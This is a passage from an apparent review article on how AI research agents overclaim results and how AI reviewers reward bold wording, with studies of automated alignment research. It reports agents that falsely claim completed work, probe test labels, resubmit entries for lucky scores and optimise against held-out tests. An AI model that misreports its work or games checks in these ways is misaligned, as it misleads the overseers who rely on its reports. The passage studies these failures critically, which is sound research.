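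| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5 smoothed half of its claims by the lower threshold and about one in 28 by the higher one. The lower threshold may be too demanding, because the skeptic agent searches the full text of every cited document for qualifications, and few literature reviews written by people would pass that check. Gemini's results are bad by either threshold.

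Singha Roy and colleagues suggest that systems smooth claims partly because they don't engage enough with their sources. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, but five of the other six systems smoothed claims more than Luna did on this set of questions. Failing to open sources therefore can't be the main reason that some systems smooth more than others.

Luna and Sol drew more careful conclusions from sources than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but described their own work less honestly. In OverclaimBench, Luna misled users in 96.2% of its incomplete runs and Sol in 94.9%, compared with 82.7% for Sonnet 5. A single overclaiming score for each model would hide this difference.

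### Newer models

The newer models in *Into the Unknown* did much better than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed completed work in 11 of its 15 papers, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only two. Opus 5 satisfied 59.5% of the integrity items, and Opus 5.5 satisfied 90.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol had already satisfied 88.7%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.8%. If this trend continues, the crudest overclaims in agents' papers may soon become rare.

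When Epoch gave its task to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both models showed signs of having memorised details of the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, but did not mention SDPO in its write-up or say that it had built on existing work. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score. Owen and Bye reasonably attribute most of Astra's score to memorisation. An audit of a model's numbers might not reveal that the model had taken credit for someone else's idea.

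Developers have noticed overclaiming too. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. They also cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment (not of all sessions).

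OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came later but still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The training may have helped somewhat, but nobody knows how these models would have behaved without it. Training a model to report that a task is impossible may not teach it to disclose that it skipped some of the work on a feasible task.

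### Three possible explanations

Agents may overclaim because they lack ability, keep poor track of their work, or learned in training to look successful. All three probably contribute, but they explain different parts of the evidence.

Lack of ability is a good explanation for the agent's sweeping negative conclusion about tabular data. The agent seems to have misjudged what a few failed tests could establish, and it did not try to hide those tests. Lack of ability is a weaker explanation for the OverclaimBench results, because any of these models can easily open a file, and more capable models from the same developer were no more likely to admit that they had left some files unopened.

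An agent that mixes up its runs may copy a number from the wrong one even if it has no tendency to exaggerate. Poor record-keeping fits the case in which Claude Fable 5 checked its experiments against the wrong list, and the finding that 128 of the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* lacked adequate files or records.

If carelessness were the whole explanation, though, agents should sometimes understate their work too, by admitting to gaps that don't exist or reporting results worse than the real ones. OverclaimBench can't show whether this happens, because it puts every run that touched all the files into one category, whatever the agent said about its coverage. Lee and colleagues' categories also don't separate errors that overstate the work from errors that understate it. Rechecking the existing reports for both kinds of error would be an easy way to find out.

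The best evidence for a learned tendency to look successful comes from Epoch's transcripts. Both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, so they didn't go ahead out of ignorance or because of a muddled log. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating intentionally, confused or behaving incoherently. Even if the cheating was deliberate, that would not show where the habit came from, although the experiments on reward-seeking make training a plausible source.

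Smyth and colleagues suggest that easy training tasks, as well as graders that can't check the work, could teach models to overclaim. The tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished finishing a task from saying it was finished, and the difference would appear only when users set longer or more tedious tasks. Models could learn to overclaim this way even if no grader had ever rewarded a false report.

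A fairly simple experiment could test whether agents falsely claim a complete review because they lose track of which files they opened or because they have learned to overclaim. Just before an agent writes its review, researchers would give it an accurate list of the files it had and had not opened. If the agent had only lost track, the false claims should almost disappear, and developers would have an easy fix. If the false claims continued, forgetfulness would no longer be a credible explanation.

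## How AI reviewers respond to bolder claims

An inflated claim does more harm if it impresses a reviewer than if the reviewer catches it, and the reviewer is increasingly likely to be another language model. In recent experiments, AI reviewers tended to score a bold version of a paper above a cautious one, and strict instructions did not reliably help.

### Where conferences use AI reviewers

AAAI-26, a large AI conference, was the first to give an AI review to every paper that reached full review in its main track. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn, then criticised and revised its draft review. It reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under a dollar each. Every paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained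 no score or recommendation, and people made all the decisions.

In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said that an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper. These ratings are weak evidence about bias, because someone who reads a single review can hardly know whether bold writing influenced it.

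AAAI continued the pilot for its 2027 conference, but now shows reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own. The conference has a special track for alignment research, although its call for papers mentions AI reviews only for the main track.

Other conferences are more cautious. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) announced two sets of rules. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to ask about the paper's strengths and weaknesses. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 people who were reviewing in return for submitting them had used language models in ways that broke the rules they agreed to. AI reviewing is therefore more common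 than official policies suggest.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* lets reviewers use limited help from AI, but they must disclose it and supply an assessment they wrote themselves. NeurIPS set up a randomised experiment in 2026 to compare unassisted reviewing with two kinds of AI assistance. NeurIPS also offers authors feedback from a Google tool, but keeps this entirely separate from peer review.

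The Alignment journal, which is still in development, plans to use AI to check new submissions for problems that an editor can verify. If the checks prove accurate, the journal may return flagged papers to their authors before an editor sees them, though authors could bypass this step. It also plans to give reviewers an AI report after they submit their own.

These venues do not officially let an AI reviewer's score decide whether a paper is accepted, but AI reviews have more influence in automated research systems. One such system, the AI Scientist, includes an AI reviewer that fills in the NeurIPS review form. The agents whose open-ended research papers were rejected by human experts had also revised those papers in response to AI criticism. If an AI reviewer favours bold writing, a system that revises its papers to score well with that reviewer may learn to write boldly.

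### The same research in bolder and more cautious words

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested how wording affects AI reviewers' scores. They took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, and removed anything that identified the authors. The language models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then rewrote the papers in full, with instructions to keep the methods, results and scientific meaning the same.

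Most of the 4,080 rewrites changed one of six features of the writing in one of two directions. For example, a model might make a paper's novelty claims more assertive in one version and more cautious in another. Two models each rewrote 120 papers once for every feature and direction, which made 2,880 rewrites. The other 1,200 changed all six features together, some over several rounds or with feedback from an AI review.

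Five AI reviewers then rated the papers on ICLR's scale, where 6 means acceptable and 10 is the highest score. They did not know which version they were reading. Li and colleagues compared each rewrite's score with the score that the same reviewer, under the same instructions, had given the original. These are the average changes for the single-feature rewrites:

| Feature of the writing | Bolder or more elaborate version | More cautious or plainer version | Gap between versions |
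|---|---|---|---|
| How assertively it claims novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| How much it emphasises favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| How broadly it frames the findings | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| How prominently it presents its contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| How formal and technical it is | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| How complex its words and sentences are | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

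AI reviewers responded much more to how the paper described its novelty, evidence and scope than to how sophisticated its prose was (last row), so a preference for sophisticated prose can't by itself explain the results.

Cautious novelty claims lowered scores by nearly twice as much as bold ones raised them, and narrow framing lowered scores by about twice as much as broad framing raised them. Careful authors would therefore lose points even if nobody else exaggerated. However, the originals were real conference submissions, and their authors had probably already presented the work favourably. There may have been less room to make the text bolder than to make it more cautious, so the two kinds of rewrite may not have changed it equally.

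Half a point can matter near the acceptance threshold. The share of reviews with a score of at least 6 was 12 percentage points higher for assertive claims of novelty than for cautious ones. The difference was 13 percentage points for emphasis on evidence and 9 for scope.

Wording about novelty and evidence affected the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation. A reviewer may reasonably prefer a paper that is easier to follow, but describing a study's novelty more confidently does not make the study sounder. Human reviewers' ratings at ICLR had almost no correlation with boldness, so bold wording may influence people less, though Li and colleagues did not ask people to score the rewrites.

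Some rewrites may have changed more than the style. The models could edit captions, tables and the interpretation of results, while the automatic checks covered structural features such as citations, equations and code. This is most worrying for the rewrites that changed the emphasis on evidence, because playing down a comparison may make a real strength harder to find. Part of that 0.59-point gap could be a sensible response to less informative writing. The gap for novelty is probably better evidence of bias.

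### Bold claims and unsupported ones

Li and colleagues told the rewriting models to stay within what the evidence supported, so the bold versions were not meant to overclaim. The experiment shows that AI reviewers favour assertive wording, but not how they respond when a claim goes beyond the results. A good reviewer might reward assertive wording and still penalise overclaiming.

Current AI reviewers may not catch overclaiming well. Li and colleagues cite a study of abstracts in which repeated rewriting, including overclaiming, substantially raised AI reviewers' scores. They also discuss an experiment by Dycke and Gurevych, who broke the connections between papers' results and their claims and found that automatic reviewers failed to detect the faulty reasoning.

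Researchers often test AI reviewers by checking how closely they agree with people, which could miss this failure. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue for testing whether AI reviewers find errors. They used a language model to plant 1,164 contradictions in versions of 257 conference papers. The review systems they tested tended to catch more of the contradictions closer to a paper's main claims. Those are the right errors to prioritize, but contradictions are easier to identify than overclaims. A paper can test two models and draw conclusions about all language models without contradicting itself.

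### Why stricter instructions did not remove the bias

An obvious remedy is to tell the reviewer to ignore style. Li and colleagues tried this with a strict prompt that required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average score across the single-feature rewrites fell from 6.30 to 4.93.

Strict instructions can lower scores without reducing bias. If strictness takes 1.36 points off both a bold paper and a cautious one, the gap between them stays the same. In fact, the average gap between assertive and cautious claims of novelty grew from 0.47 points with ordinary instructions to 0.61 with strict ones. For the emphasis on evidence, it grew from 0.46 to 0.72.

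The strict prompt's effect on the bias varied by reviewer. Averaged over the two rewriting models, the novelty gap grew from 0.71 to 0.87 points for GPT-5 mini but shrank from 0.65 to 0.50 for Qwen 3.5 Flash.

The strict prompt may have failed partly because of its exception, which allowed presentation to count if it changed the scientific assessment. Assertive wording seems to have changed that assessment. A reviewer that mistakes confidence for merit can therefore follow the instruction and still be biased. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

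Strict instructions brought the AI reviewers' scores closer to human ones overall. Human reviewers gave the original papers an average rating of 4.78, while the five AI reviewers' averages ranged from 5.20 to 7.72 with ordinary instructions and from 4.27 to 6.46 with strict ones. A conference that looked only at these averages might conclude that strict instructions had fixed its AI reviewer.

### Differences between reviewers

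With ordinary instructions, the novelty gap for GPT-5.5 was 0.16 points, less than a quarter of the gap for GPT-5 mini. Its ranking of the original papers was also the closest to the human reviewers' ranking. Better reviewers may therefore be harder to sway, but five models are too few to establish this.

Claude Sonnet 5 behaved differently from the others. It lowered its scores by about 0.1 points for assertive claims of novelty and by about 0.5 for cautious ones. Someone who tested it only with bold rewrites would think that it penalised boldness and would miss the much larger penalty for caution.

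The score a paper started with also mattered. When an AI reviewer had given the original a score between 1 and 3, rewrites that emphasised the evidence gained an average of 1.05 points with ordinary instructions. When the original had scored between 8 and 10, such rewrites lost an average of 0.19. Much of this difference is probably regression to the mean. An unusually low score is often partly bad luck, so a second review will tend to be higher whatever the author changes. Comparing the bold and cautious versions mostly avoids this, because both come from the same original.

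Wording affected AI reviews of papers that people had rated highly at least as much as it affected reviews of papers they had rated poorly, so a conference could not solve the problem by using AI reviewers only for its stronger submissions.

### Spin in medical abstracts

Li and colleagues tried to keep bold claims within the evidence, but spin in medical abstracts often goes beyond it. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 language models 30 spun abstracts and 30 versions rewritten without the spin. The abstracts came from the SPIIN trial, in which clinicians rated cancer treatments more favourably after reading the spun versions.

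The models were moderately good at recognising spin. When Yun and colleagues asked whether each abstract contained any, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time.

Spin influenced the models even though they could recognise it. They rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, on the same 0 to 10 scale the clinicians had used. The models' ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the spun abstracts, compared with 0.71 points higher for the clinicians. Every model had a larger difference than the clinicians, including the models best at detecting spin.

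In one example, the spun abstract concluded that adding a new procedure to a standard examination gave a "clinically meaningful increase" in the detection of precancerous changes in some women. The rewritten version gave the main result for the whole trial, that the combination was no more effective. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 for the spun abstract and 3 for the rewritten one. The two versions reported different numbers, so here too omission may explain part of the difference in ratings.

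The comparison with clinicians may exaggerate how much more easily the models are swayed. If language models use more of the rating scale than people do, the same change in assessment will produce a bigger difference in their ratings. Dividing each difference by the usual spread of that reader's ratings would make the comparison fairer. The models would probably still look worse, since their difference was nearly five times as large as the clinicians'.

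Spin also carried over into the models' summaries of the abstracts. Yun and colleagues asked all 22 models for summaries that a ten-year-old could understand, then had three of the models rate the treatments from these summaries alone. The three models rated the treatments' benefit higher when the summaries came from spun abstracts, by 2.47 to 4.32 points depending on the rater. No people rated the summaries, and the three raters were susceptible to spin, so the effect on human readers could be smaller. But an AI reviewer that relies on another model's summary could be influenced by spin in an abstract it never saw.

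Yun and colleagues tested three ways to reduce the effect, each of which changed only the prompt:

| Prompt | Difference in benefit ratings between spun and unspun abstracts |
|---|---|
| Original question | 3.38 |
| Question plus the model's own earlier verdict on whether the abstract was spun | 2.59 |
| Question plus the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| Model looks for spin first, then rates the benefit in the same answer | 1.14 |

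The last method worked best, and it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which abstracts are spun. It may have succeeded where Li and colleagues' strict prompt failed because it made the model judge spin specifically before giving a rating. But the tasks were quite different, and a search for spin might have found nothing in the rewriting study because its bold papers were supposed to stay within their evidence.

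The remedies were less effective on a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o wrote the unspun versions. The original difference was 1.99 points. Supplying the correct verdict reduced it to 1.05, but supplying the model's own verdict left it at 2.00. Looking for spin first helped somewhat, but less than with the cancer trials. The models' own verdicts about spin were right only 60% of the time on this set.

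All 22 models are now old, and today's best models may be much harder to mislead. But Li and colleagues tested newer models, and their results suggest that the problem has not disappeared.

### An illustration of repeated selection

A half-point bias could matter more when a system repeatedly uses AI scores to decide which drafts to keep. The following calculation illustrates this with assumed numbers, except for the 0.54-point gap between assertive and cautious claims of novelty.

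Suppose a research agent writes a bold draft and a cautious draft of the same results, and an AI reviewer scores both. On average, the bold draft scores 0.54 points higher. Each score also contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance that the bold draft wins is

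Φ(0.54/√2) ≈ Φ(0.38) ≈ 0.65

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a certain value.

If a bold draft has a 65% chance of beating a cautious one, its odds of winning are about 1.85 to 1. Suppose the agent learns from the winners, and each round multiplies its odds of writing boldly by 1.85. If it starts with an even split, the odds after n rounds are 1.85ⁿ to 1. The share of bold drafts rises to 65% after one round, 77% after two, 86% after three, 92% after four and 96% after five. This happens even though the reviewer's preference is never strong and the cautious draft still wins about one comparison in three.

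The multiplication rule is the most questionable assumption. It resembles the RLHF formula, which multiplies an answer's odds by a factor that depends on its reward, but other ways of selecting drafts increase the bold share more slowly. Suppose a system instead picked pairs of drafts at random from a large pool and kept the higher-scoring draft in each pair. Many pairs would contain two bold drafts or two cautious ones, and the reviewer's bias would make no difference in those pairs, so the bold share would be about 83% after five rounds.

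The result also depends on the reviewer. With GPT-5.5's gap of 0.16 points and the original multiplication rule, the bold share would be about 71% after five rounds. Noisier scores would also slow the change. If their standard deviation were 2, the bold share would reach about 82%.

Averaging several reviews would reduce the noise in the scores but not the bias, so the bold draft would win more often. With four independent reviews of each draft, the noise would halve and the bold draft would win about 78% of the time. Using several different models might not help much either, since the five reviewers in the rewriting study generally had the same preference.

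The effect would be weaker when a reviewer compares papers about different experiments, because a better experiment can easily outweigh half a point for wording. The illustration fits best when an agent chooses between drafts of the same results, because those drafts differ mainly in how they describe the work.

The gap might also shrink as drafts become bolder. When Li and colleagues applied the combined six-feature rewrite three times in a row, any gain after the first round came mostly in the second. This suggests that wording can raise scores only so far, though it doesn't test the illustration directly, because they did not select the higher-scoring drafts.

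A reviewer that checked claims against the results could stop the process or reverse it. If it deducted an average of 0.54 points from bold drafts for unsupported claims, the two kinds of draft would win equally often and the split would stay even. With a larger penalty, cautious drafts would replace bold ones. The penalty would have to apply only to claims the results did not support, or agents would learn to understate good findings.

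## How overclaiming could distort automated alignment research

Overclaiming by agents would do the most harm in research that developers use to decide whether a model is safe, especially if AI reviewers that favour bold framing help to select that research. Agents have already produced some impressive alignment results, which are mostly real but narrower than several published accounts suggest. Most of the exaggeration so far has come from companies and journalists, not from the agents' own reports.

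### Weak models teaching stronger ones

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model supplies. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. (Jiaxin Wen also led the earlier experiment on RLHF and misleading answers.)

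They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and is right 75% of the time has a PGR of 0.75.

The task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. The teacher was a small open model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was another with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days (800 hours of combined agent time), which cost about $18,000.

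This comparison somewhat favors the agents. They could invent methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they could keep whichever method happened to suit the test questions. But that kind of luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.74.

Some agents cheated. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a set of maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), explains that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. They had not predicted the tricks, so they may have missed others. Some of the tricks also worked on harder questions that the researchers had set aside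 to test whether methods generalised.

The agents' best method did well on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code. Wen and colleagues then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Wen and colleagues identify the method in that production trial as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, so it was weaker than the method that reached 0.97. Anthropic's summary mistakenly calls it the agents' "most effective method". The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the mistake, and its full headline adds that the results then "vanished in production". Here the overclaim makes the agents look worse. A single trial that finds no clear improvement from a weaker method can't show that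 the 0.97 result vanished.

At most, this evidence shows that Claude agents found a much better method for one prediction task with two small models than two researchers had found by tuning existing methods, and that the agents' method also worked on two other tasks. Whether the method would help train a production model is unknown. Wen and colleagues go a little further when they write that the agents "outperform human researchers", but they limit their conclusion to research whose outcome a program can score. Anthropic also warns that the result does not mean that current models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

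### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on a wider range of problems. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and tried ways to train the behaviour out of a small open model, and shared their scores. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents knew which three to five benchmarks determined their scores but never saw the test questions.

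For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third gets about 20%, although the ordinary average is 60%. These are the winning methods' results:

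| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% |
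| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been optimising. Some of these tests were closer to the originals than others. The power-seeking test, for example, used a different set of games from the same benchmark. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the largest had only about 14 billion parameters.

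A further test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and a judge model scores the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison, but by varying amounts. On prompt injection, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst), which is 86% of the way to a perfect score and in line with the benchmarks. On deception, it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, which is 28% of the way.

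The 82% and the 28% for deception are not strictly comparable, because the audit scores the worst behaviour anywhere in a conversation. Still, a reader who saw only the 82% would expect a much more honest model. A mid-ranked method on the deception leaderboard did about as well as the winner in the audit, so the later benchmark gains may not have made the model more honest. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures and leave this question open.

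They also tested how misleading a single benchmark can be. A team of agents that optimised for one prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but the same method closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap on two others. A paper that reported only the first result could have claimed a major advance against prompt injection without misstating any figures.

#### Side effects and comparisons with people

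Anthropic's announcement of the August study states that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", but the winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, maths or instruction following. The winning methods passed because the instruction-following test was small, so a drop generally had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count as significant.

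If the training had no effect on instruction following, the models would get worse at it in all ten comparisons about one time in a thousand by chance. The true chance is somewhat higher because several comparisons share the same untrained model, but the training probably did make the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that their check can rule out a collapse but can't establish that capability is unchanged.

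Chen and colleagues have since made small edits that narrow some of their claims to match the evidence. They first wrote that the agents improved safety "while preserving general capability", then changed this to "largely preserving". They also retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which drops the word "reliably" and limits the scope to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

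The study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven. However, the researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and could not test or revise it, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

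A chart in Anthropic's announcement shows that agents closed 85% of the gap in the deception results and people closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, but the 20% is the average of all the human proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best human proposal closed roughly two thirds of the gap. The agents still did better, but by much less than the chart suggests.

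Claude Sonnet 5 devised extra training for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution closed 65% of the safety gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls it "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production alignment procedure.

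Calling one procedure "more efficient" suggests that both do the same job. But production training has to deal with much more than the ten failures in this audit, and Sonnet 5 chose its solution by how well it scored on that same audit. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. The finding is good evidence for the more modest but still interesting claim that a small amount of well-chosen training can greatly improve an audit score.

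In similar week-long runs on two larger open models, the methods with the highest safety scores tended to make the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers rejected the top-scoring method on the 32-billion-parameter model for this reason. It scored 48.0 on a combined safety measure, while the best method they accepted scored 21.6. Without a separate check on refusals, the agents could truthfully have reported an improvement more than twice as large.

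The researchers did not test whether the improvements persist after further reinforcement learning, and they could not study failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, although the monitor may have missed some cheating.

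Four Signals' *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) reproduces a headline from The New Stack, a technology news site. "Fixed" is wrong even on the study's own measure, because the winning method for sycophancy left about three quarters of the gap open. A fair headline might be "Claude agents improve ten safety scores in small AI models".

### When the score misses the point

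Both Anthropic studies depended on people choosing a sensible score for the agents to improve. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases in which improving the score did not serve the purpose of the research. In each run, four to six Claude agents submitted a couple of hundred pieces of work, and a leaderboard ranked them. The researchers also paused agents midway to ask them what they were trying to do.

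In the first case, the agents had to teach a model invented combinations of concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The check-ins later showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had started optimising directly against the test that was supposed to be held out. A third had decided that the scores were mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries in the hope that one would score well by chance. The cheating did not ruin the research, but the researcher had missed it despite knowing the task well.

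The third case went much worse. The agents were supposed to gather evidence that Claude was spreading its own opinions among AI safety researchers, and to write a blog post arguing this. Language models judged the post. The agents discovered that the judges might give the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. When the researchers asked them to try something new, the agents made a slightly larger edit to the phrasing, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting.

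A report on this run could accurately state that the score had gone up, but claiming that the research had improved would be an overclaim, even if every number in the report were real. The agents' behaviour fits Greenblatt's hypothesis that models pursue apparent success, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they were following the prompt's instruction to maximise the score. The Arcadia researchers add that telling the agents which conclusion to argue for may have encouraged them to cheat.

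The second case was the most successful, apparently by accident. The task was to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they designed harder tests and eventually found a method that worked. The researchers suggest that the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could not raise their score any further. A repeat run went much the same way, which makes this explanation more believable, but the evidence still comes from only one task.

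Arcadia Impact chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is. The check-ins are also imperfect evidence. One question, whether the agent would behave differently without a competition, is rather leading. The repeated submissions are firmer evidence because they are in the record whatever the agents say about them.

The researchers underrated some runs too. They dismissed a repeat of the blog-post run as worthless, but the check-ins showed stretches of real work. One agent, for example, had collected and analysed posts from an alignment forum. Agents' descriptions of their work also became harder to understand as the runs went on. People who must judge hundreds of jargon-filled submissions on a quick impression may therefore overrate a bad run or underrate a good one.

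### A convincing but wrong safety assessment

Each of these errors concerns a single project. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider what happens when a developer combines the results of many projects into one judgment. They start from a plan in which each generation of agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe.

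The plan's final product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either, but argue that the assessment could still be convincing and badly wrong.

The argument begins with tasks that people are bad at checking. Experts can agree on whether a proof is valid or whether code runs, but they may not agree on what an experiment with a small model implies about a much more capable one. Even when they do agree, they may be wrong. RLHF would then teach agents to repeat the mistake, and reviewers with the same blind spots would approve it.

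Alignment research depends on many of these judgments because it can measure safety only indirectly. A developer cannot safely test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. Someone must instead judge how much can be inferred about that model from honesty tests, probes and experiments on models deliberately made to misbehave.

The last step is to combine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason. An assessor who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, so the overall assessment can overclaim even if every paper describes its own uncertainty accurately.

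Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to be worse in several ways. Copies of one model share weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Agents can produce more papers than people have time to check properly, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

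In most fields, later work would gradually expose these errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and physicists eventually abandoned the idea because of experimental results. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

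Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for work that people can't reliably check. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over, but they would struggle to confirm that it had. Or they could break a hard judgment into smaller questions for people to answer. Some of those questions would still require judgment, and existing schemes have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

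The argument shows persuasively how an assessment could go wrong, but there is little evidence of how often it would. Some of the evidence comes from tasks that are easy to check. For example, Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. This shows that models make false claims, but people caught these, and the worry is about errors people would miss.

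### Five studies with a shared flaw

An invented example shows how much a shared flaw can matter. Suppose that five studies look for signs of scheming in a new model, and that each would miss scheming 20% of the time if it were there. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

Now suppose that all five rely on the same set of AI-labelled transcripts, and there is a 10% chance that the labels are so poor that every study misses the scheming. The shared flaw accounts for half of each study's 20% error rate. When the labels are fine, each study must therefore have an error rate q such that

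0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2

This gives q = 1/9, or about 11%. The chance that all five studies miss the scheming is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 0.10002, or about 10%

Each study is as reliable as before, but the chance that they all fail is more than 300 times higher. Adding studies barely helps if they use the same labels. The chance that ten studies all fail would be about one in ten million if they were independent, but with shared labels it is still about 10%.

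An overall safety assessment also needs a starting estimate. Say the developer initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model was scheming, and that the studies never raise a false alarm. After five clean results, Bayes' rule gives

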